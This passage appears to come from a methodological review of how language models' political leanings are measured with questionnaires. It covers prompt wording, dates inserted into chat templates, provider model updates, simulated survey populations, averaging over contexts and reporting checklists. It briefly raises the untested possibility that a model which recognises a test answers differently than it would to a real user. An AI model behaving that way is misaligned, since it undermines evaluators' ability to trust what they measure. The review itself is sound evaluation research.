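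Barmettler's results challenge the broader claim. He gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then had flagship models vote on the referendums and compared these votes with the parties' official recommendations. On the questionnaire, the eight models that gave enough answers to both agreed with the Social Democrats more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. Agreement shifted away from the left in all eight models.

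One possible explanation for the contrast, offered by Barmettler, is that questionnaires ask about principles, while referendums present concrete decisions. But the questionnaire also had four answer options and the referendums had two, which Barmettler warns accounts for part of the drop in agreement. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary.

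GPT-5.4 may also have recalled some referendum results from its training data. It voted with the majority on 12 of the 13 referendums in which the winning side got no more than 55%, and a model with ordinary centrist opinions would be unlikely to match so many close results. A model that votes for the side it knows won will seem to agree with whichever parties win most often, which in Switzerland are probably the centrist ones.

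Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it voted with the left or the right in the referendums. But with only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship. The evidence that models' average lean differs between the questionnaire and the referendums is much stronger than the evidence that their positions on the two are unrelated.

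The mix of topics can produce the same kind of disagreement between questionnaires. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models which looked moderate overall often gave strongly partisan answers that offset one another. A model's answers could be to the left of committed Democrats' on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans' on another. If a model gave left-leaning answers to 80% of items on the environment and 30% of items on crime, it would score 55%, slightly left of the middle, on a questionnaire with ten items on each topic. It would score 42.5% on one with five items on the environment and fifteen on crime. Both questionnaires could be reliable and still support different conclusions about the model's overall leaning.

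Even the way an evaluator writes a neutral request can create a lean. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two methods of writing prompts on six contested topics, such as immigration and the war in Ukraine. One method inserts a phrase about the topic into a fixed template, such as "Write an essay about [topic]". In the other, a language model writes each prompt, using real users' prompts as examples. Each method produced 2,700 prompts.

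Chalkidis found that the two sets gave systematically different estimates of the same model's political stance. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral, because the templated prompts then exaggerated the model's lean in the direction the inserted phrase suggested. The case study covered only two models, but it shows how an evaluator can mistake the influence of the prompt's wording for the model's own view.

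The templated prompts were also less realistic. People shown a real, a templated and a model-written prompt side by side ranked the templated one most likely to be genuine in 25% of cases, the real one in 39% and the model-written one in 36%. Language models distinguished the templated prompts even more clearly. Chalkidis suggests that a model that recognises a test may answer differently from how it would answer a user, but he didn't test this.

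### Claims that one model leans further than another

Comparing two models removes any shift that a context causes in both, but not the model-by-context interaction, which can reverse their order.

Comparing scores from separate studies can put models in the wrong order even if each study reports its own result correctly. In the table above, Mistral scored as more libertarian than GPT-3.5 (−3.5 against −1.9) when the prompt asked how each model "perceives" the statements. But if one paper had used this wording for Mistral and another had asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, GPT-3.5 would have seemed more libertarian, at −4.4.

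Using the same wording for both models is safer, but wording can still affect each model differently. Mistral scored further left with "perceives" than with "perspective", and GPT-3.5 scored closer to the centre with "perceives" than with "state". An evaluator who used only "perceives" would have found an economic gap of 4.5 points, which probably overstates the usual difference between the two models.

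Estimates of how much context matters vary widely. Barmettler cites earlier work in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in political scores and phrasing explained less than 2%. In Hung's experiment, most of the difference between models' preferences depended on the question format. The two results are compatible if rewording a question changes models' relative positions much less than changing the format does. The first result also depends on how different the models are. If a study includes a few extreme models, the choice of model will explain most of the variation even when the models in the middle are too close to rank.

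When Vasilyev repeated a prompt on the same day, a configuration's ratings of presidential actions changed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Ratings from two different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, more than the change between reruns, so the models' judgments did differ. Claude Opus 5's ratings at two effort settings differed by 0.38 points, about as much as the ratings at each setting differed from their own rerun, so there is little basis for saying that its judgments differ between the two settings.

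All five configurations ranked Obama's administration first, then Biden's and Trump's two terms, in the same order. However, Vasilyev used only one prompt for these ratings, which was in English and named the administrations. He found that the ratings were stable over days and across chatbots, while Röttger and colleagues found that older models changed their answers with the wording. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies varied different things.

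### Claims that a model's views have changed

When an evaluator repeats a questionnaire after six months, several things have usually changed. The chat template may insert a new date, the provider may have updated the model behind the same name, and the hosting software or hardware may be different. If the chatbot can search the web, it will also find newer pages. A difference between the two scores could come from any of these changes.

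Political scientists encountered this problem in 2023, when they used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to imitate participants in American election surveys. They ran the same prompt in April, June and July. June's answers were slightly less extreme than April's, but the overall difference was no larger than expected from sampling. In July, the coldest ratings of social and political groups had become warmer and the warmest had become cooler. The most likely cause is OpenAI's update to the model on 25 June, but the researchers couldn't find out what the company had changed.

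More frequent measurements help locate such changes. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions. Some versions added instructions, such as a request to explain the reasoning, and others added details about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

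The researchers divided the questions by whether the answers should change during the campaign. The 158 stable questions covered topics such as the election process and candidates' records before 2024. The other 415 were about the campaign itself, such as who would win a state. If answers to the stable questions suddenly change, the likely cause is the model or the system around it. If only answers about the campaign change, the cause could also be news, at least for a model that can search the web.

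Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from the same model's average answer. This method can detect changes in style as well as substance. On 3 September, for example, the wording of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals to predict the vote changed slightly, but their meaning stayed nearly the same.

The researchers could explain only some of the sudden changes. A change in GPT-4o's answers around 2 October coincided with a new version of the model. But on 3 September, the answers of several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic changed. The two companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day, and the researchers had requested fixed versions of at least two of the Claude models. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model at about that date, so a change in their own software is a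 possible explanation.

Dividing questions into stable and changeable ones can suggest why a model's answers changed, but it can't establish the cause. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions about the campaign but not on the stable ones, even though this version had no web access and couldn't have learned any news. Some answers also varied from day to day at a temperature of zero, most noticeably those of Gemini 1.0 Pro. An evaluator who questioned that model only twice might have mistaken this noise for a trend.

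Vasilyev's month of ratings shows how easily a user could miss a change in the service. On 27 September 2026, Mistral moved his account to a new version of its app. The most visible sign was a renamed option, but the chatbot's explanations became about three times as long, its average confidence dropped from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and its ratings became milder. For five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave ratings of zero much more often than usual, then returned to normal. Anthropic's published system prompt didn't change then, and Vasilyev couldn't identify the cause.

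Apart from such episodes, the ratings drifted slowly. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Vasilyev attributes the first increase mainly to item order, which he changed every day but kept the same for both of that day's runs.

The date may also have contributed, because it changed at the same time as the order and Anthropic's apps include it in the system prompt. Whatever the causes, changing incidental parts of the prompt overnight had about as much effect as the following three and a half weeks did.

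An evaluator who wants to show that a model's political lean has changed between versions has to separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the date in the prompt. Suppose a model scores −2.0 on an economic scale in March and its successor scores −1.4 in September. If the March version scores −1.5 when the prompt gives September's date, most of the apparent change came from the date. Evaluators can't run this check once the provider has withdrawn the old version. They can then say that people who use the service get different answers, but not that the model's political lean has changed.

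### Claims that a model matches a population

The political scientists who repeated their ChatGPT prompt in 2023 mainly wanted to know whether the model could replace human respondents. They gave it descriptions of 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Study, including each person's age, income, race and party. The model then answered as each person, rating feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 to 100.

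The model's average rating of every group was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, because the standard deviation measures how much individual people differ. With 7,530 respondents, the human average has a standard error of less than 0.6 points, so a model's average could differ from it by many points and still pass.

The model matched real respondents less well on how the ratings varied with characteristics such as age and education than it did on average ratings. Of these relationships, 48% differed significantly between the model and the real respondents. In about a third of those cases, or about 15% of all the relationships tested, a researcher using the simulated data would have got the direction of the relationship wrong.

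The simulated answers also varied too little. A researcher relying on them would plan for 33 respondents to detect a rise in partisan hostility since 2012 with 99% power, while the real data imply a sample of about 300. This validity problem is unrelated to incidental context, so fixing the date or randomising the question order wouldn't correct it.

Other evidence suggests that a good match with human answers may depend on the prompt. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models a questionnaire on 19 personal values and compared the answers with those of 53,472 people. People who care strongly about one value tend to care about related values and less about conflicting ones. With the standard instructions, the models did not produce a population with this pattern.

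The pattern appeared most clearly when each prompt told the model to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. The models evidently could reproduce how human values relate to one another. But the researchers had written the differences between respondents into the prompts, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would produce a realistic population without those instructions. Trying many prompts and reporting only the best match has the same problem, because another questionnaire might need a different prompt.

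### Are people just as inconsistent?

People's survey answers also depend on wording and order. Defenders of survey-based evaluation sometimes argue that if we accept polls despite this, we shouldn't reject results from models for the same fault. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people are sensitive to wording but consider models' instability much more extreme. However, their experiments didn't include human respondents.

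Moore and colleagues gave their questions on controversial American topics to 165 people and found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions about one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 (70B). They tested larger models than the two for which Röttger and colleagues compared wordings, and they measured average inconsistency, which is less strict than counting any contradiction among ten wordings.

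The inconsistency scoring favours models over people because, for each question, the researchers recorded a model's probabilities but only a person's chosen answer. If a model's probability of supporting euthanasia drops from 60% to 40% between two wordings, its inconsistency score is a small fraction of the maximum. A person whose opinion shifts by the same amount may answer yes and then no, which counts as a complete reversal. The advantage is smaller for models that are nearly certain of every answer.

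Even if models and people were equally inconsistent, their answers wouldn't necessarily be comparable. Suppose 50% of people and 50% of a model's simulated respondents support a policy, and an earlier question raises support among people to 57%. The simulation is still accurate if the question also raises the model's figure to 57%, but it is off by 14 points if the question lowers that figure to 43%, even though both groups moved by the same amount. A model has to show the same effects in the same direction to resemble people, and the 2024 comparison of nine models found that they often didn't.

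When context shifts a model's answers the same way it shifts people's, this helps a researcher who is simulating a poll, but not an auditor who wants to know the model's own political lean. An answer that depends on the previous question is equally weak evidence of that lean whether or not people would react the same way.

Perfect consistency is too strict a standard. Pollsters accept that some answers change, measure how much, and limit their conclusions accordingly. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value, and Vasilyev notes that agreement between chatbots doesn't make their judgments correct.

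### When each claim survives

The five claims need different evidence, so the same context effect may rule out one and leave another intact.

| Claim | Conditions under which it survives |
|---|---|
| A model picks a given option | It picks that option under nearly all reasonable wordings, orders and dates, and takes the same position when it answers in its own words. |
| A model leans one way overall | Its score is further from the centre than incidental context moves it, and a different instrument with another mix of topics puts it on the same side. |
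| One model leans further than another | Both models answer the same items in the same contexts, and their order stays the same across those contexts. |
| A model's views have changed | The old and new versions still differ when both receive the same dates and run on the same hosting setup, and the gap is larger than the variation between reruns. |
| A model matches a population | The match covers the spread of answers and the relationships between them as well as the averages, and holds for questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. |

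A claim that fails its test may still be true in a narrower form. Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, which apply only to the setting the evaluator tested. For example, an accurate local claim about GPT-3.5 would be that, in a forced choice, it agreed with the statement about sex outside marriage when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view".

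## Fixing, varying and reporting the context

To support a local claim, an evaluator needs answers from only one incidental context, as long as they keep that context fixed and report it. To support a broader claim, such as that a model leans left whatever the date, they need to vary the context and can then average the results.

Fixing the context makes a result repeatable, but the result can still be unusual. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* used one prompt template and one description of each group to make its results repeatable, noting that researchers have no agreed way to find the best prompt. Zahran and colleagues, whose questions had right answers, compared 14 or 15 plausible dates on each benchmark, including those that changed a model's output most. The median gap between the best and worst dates was 6.2 points, and gpt-oss (20B) scored 49.0% on IFEval with one date and 72.9% with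 another. Two teams that each fixed a different one of those two dates could therefore get repeatable results that disagree.

Varying the context takes more runs than fixing it, but it estimates the average answer over a range of contexts, and the evaluator has to state that range. An evaluator can also do both, for example by choosing sixteen contexts at random and publishing the list. Others can then repeat the result, and it doesn't depend on a single date or paragraph.

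### Removing or pinning the date

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor solved examples reliably remove the date's effect on tests with right answers, so evaluators have to control the date itself. They should first read the whole prompt with the study's real system prompt in place, because the system prompt can change whether the date appears. For an open model, the software that applies the chat template can return the finished text instead of passing it to the model.

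The next step is to remove the date or pin it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing it where possible and leaving the rest of the template unchanged, while Zahran and colleagues recommend pinning it. The method depends on the model:

- The Llama templates accept a date from the evaluator's program.
- For Granite and Mistral's model, writing any system prompt removes the date.
- SmolLM3 leaves out its date block if the system prompt contains the text "/system_override".
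- For other templates, the evaluator can override the system prompt or edit the template.

Removing the date avoids an arbitrary choice, but the answers can then reflect whatever period the model defaults to. In *ViAdminShift*, the map of Vietnam that Meta's Muse Glimmer used depended on the block giving the knowledge cutoff and the date. Without the block, the model gave only the outdated answer for 89% of one set of wards. The date is therefore better pinned for items that depend on the period and removed for the rest.

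A pinned date should be real, close to the time of the study, and later than any knowledge cutoff in the template, because dates far from the present made the Llama models refuse more questions. There is no reason to search for a better date, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found none that was generally good, and an evaluator who tried several could end up choosing the one that gave the result they wanted.

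The evaluator should then save the finished prompt with every answer, in case the template has fallen back on a built-in date, as it did for the Open LLM Leaderboard. The published results should give the date alongside the decoding settings.

### When the provider adds the date

If a provider inserts the date on its server, an evaluator can't remove it, but can stop it from affecting a comparison by running all the models or contexts on the same day. A run that passes midnight may contain two dates. Asking the model for the date in separate conversations at the start and end of the run would usually reveal this.

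Repeating the questionnaire on several days shows how much the score varies from day to day. Running it twice each day, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with GPT-5.1, helps separate that variation from ordinary noise, but not from the effects of other changes on the provider's servers.

The evaluator can also state a different date in the prompt, but some models follow the provider's date instead. A developer described this conflict in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* and asked OpenAI to let customers switch off or override the inserted date.

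The position of the stated date also affects answers. In *ViAdminShift*'s factual questions, moving the sentence "today is ..." from the system prompt into the question reduced the share of outdated answers in six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. An instruction in the system prompt to answer as of a given date helped only three models and made GPT-5.6 Terra worse. Putting the date in the question gives it more influence, which is useful in a survey about a particular period but could introduce a new context effect when the date is incidental.

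### How averaging works

Suppose a model's political score runs from 0 to 100, and changes of context move it with a standard deviation of 4 points. A score from one randomly chosen context will typically be about 4 points away from the average over all such contexts. With 16 randomly chosen contexts, the standard error of the average is much smaller:

standard error = 4 / √16 = 1 point

Halving the standard error from context again, from 1 point to 0.5, would take 64 contexts. But if the choice of survey items contributes a standard error of 3 points, the total is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points, with 16 contexts and about 3.0 points with 64. Adding items would then help more than adding contexts.

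The formula assumes that the evaluator chooses the contexts independently and at random from the stated range. Sixteen dates in January would be a poor sample of the year for Llama 3.2 (3B), whose output changes far more in January than on a typical date. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which doesn't use opinion items, treats its prompts as a sample from a wider set of common prompting strategies. Naming the set matters because the average applies only to contexts from that set.

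Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the sampled contexts share. Suppose a model would average 50 across all reasonable prompts, but every prompt in the study uses a forced choice that adds 3 points. Averaging over 16 contexts would give about 53, with a standard error of 1 point. Averaging over 1,600 would still give about 53, but with a standard error of 0.1 points, so the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong figure.

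### Averaging on opinion items

Opinion items may need averaging across prompt versions more than factual ones. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) made the same seven kinds of prompt change to three tests with right answers and three opinion questionnaires. It measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer. Across four model families, average consistency was 0.85 on the tests and 0.79 on the questionnaires.

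When the researchers changed the order of the options, consistency on the tests was only 0.49, which is doubtful because the models usually find the right answer wherever it appears. The researchers may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for. Without the changes of order, average consistency is still lower on opinion items (0.86) than on the tests (0.91).

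Kamal and colleagues also show why the sampled contexts have to cover different kinds of change. On opinion items, consistency was 0.93 when they replaced words with synonyms but 0.74 when they changed the layout. An evaluator who averaged over eight sets of synonyms would probably underestimate how much the answers vary.

*The Generation Gap* found inconsistent answers across eight prompts on 56.3% of its World Values Survey questions, but still averaged over the prompts because most of the inconsistencies were small. On 45 of the 249 questions, however, no more than three of the eight prompts produced the same answer. The average for such a question may be an answer the model rarely gives.

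Averaging option numbers can also produce nonsense when the options have no order. One World Values Survey question asks which national aim is most important. Option 1 is maintaining order, option 2 is giving people more say in government, and option 3 is fighting rising prices. If a model chose option 1 on four prompts and option 3 on four others, the average would be 2, an aim it never chose. Averaging each option's share of the answers avoids this, giving 50% for option 1 and 50% for option 3. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that even the capital letter in "God" sometimes changed a model's answers. It then averaged the shares over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and reports more stable results.

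In the largest of these studies, *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. They also varied the instructions, the introductory text, the answer labels and the order of the options. With persona prompts, there were 134,400 possible combinations. They tested 300 for each model and condition, chosen so that every setting appeared often enough. For example, each language appeared about 21 times and each of the five instructions about 60 times.

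Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language alone often moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A model that always chose the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis if the options kept their usual order. Debevc and colleagues removed this bias by reversing the options and their labels in a balanced way, which brings that model's score to zero.

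A score near zero can mean that the model's answers didn't depend on the questions. The smallest model, Gemma 3 (1B), scored close to the centre, but its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than chance. Reversing the options doesn't remove every response habit, because a model that agrees with every statement will choose "agree" wherever that option appears.

Debevc and colleagues also found that greedy decoding can make a score look more stable than it is, because it hides near-ties that averaging the options' probabilities would show. But the 300 prompts all asked for an immediate choice, and the scores changed when the models first wrote an answer in their own words. Adding more prompts in the original format could not have revealed this. The evidence for the size of the change is limited, because there were only 12 closely matched pairs of prompts for each model.

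### Human answers as examples

Another method gives the model more context instead of averaging over prompts without any. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had completed as candidates. Each prompt contained one politician's yes or no answers to 60 questions, and the model had to predict the same politician's answer to a new question on a topic such as state security.

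The researchers repeated this for all the politicians and averaged the model's probability of yes. They defined bias as the difference between this average and the share of politicians who had said yes. If the model's average was 65% and 60% of the politicians had said yes, the bias was 5 percentage points.

The study measured stability by asking each of seven questions in 50 paraphrases. The table shows the standard deviation of the bias across paraphrases, in percentage points.

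| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo (7B) | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

The examples made every model more stable. For the largest Llama model, the standard deviation fell from 30.1 to 11.5 points. Averaging the results from seven random paraphrases of the question, without examples, would give about the same precision, since 30.1/√7 is 11.4. It would take far fewer prompts, because the method of Haller and colleagues needs a long prompt for each politician, but the two methods measure different things.

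In three of the five models, examples with random answers worked about as well as examples with real ones, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to give. A stable answer isn't necessarily an informed one. With real examples, OLMo answered "no" in 1,156 of 1,222 cases.

The main objection is that the examples themselves may determine the answer. Replacing real answers with random ones changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed their direction, as it did for the largest Llama model's score on the free market. The last example had an especially strong influence. Since the questions always came in the same order, averaging over politicians didn't vary which question came last.

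Using the bias score to describe a model's own views is also a problem. The largest Llama model predicted 89% of the politicians' answers correctly and had an average bias of only 5 points. A model that follows the examples this closely will score near zero whatever it would say without them. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't rule out bias when the model has no examples. They define bias as a failure to adjust to the context, so their method suits a simulation of known respondents better than an audit of a chatbot that people question directly.

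*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) supports using real answers in simulations. It gave models half of each person's survey answers and asked them to infer the rest. Results were similar across several wordings of the instruction to answer consistently. Neither study changed the date or added an unrelated paragraph, so it isn't known whether real answers would protect against those context effects too.

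### What to report

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research that begins with what the researchers used the model for. A survey-based evaluation should report:

- The purpose of the study and the claim it makes, because these determine which parts of the prompt are incidental.
- The exact model version, the hosting service, the software versions and the dates of the runs, because a change in any of these can change the answers.
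- The full prompt, including the date and where it came from, so that others can repeat the test. If the provider adds hidden text, readers need to know that the published prompt is incomplete.
- The order of the items and options, and whether the items shared a conversation, because earlier answers can affect later ones. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), for example, put its World Values Survey questions in a single conversation.
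- The method of reading answers and the number of refusals, because different methods can give different answers and refusals change which items count.
- The contexts tested and how the evaluator chose them, because an average applies only to the range they came from.
- The variation between contexts and between identical reruns, for single items as well as the total, because a stable total can hide items whose answers switch.
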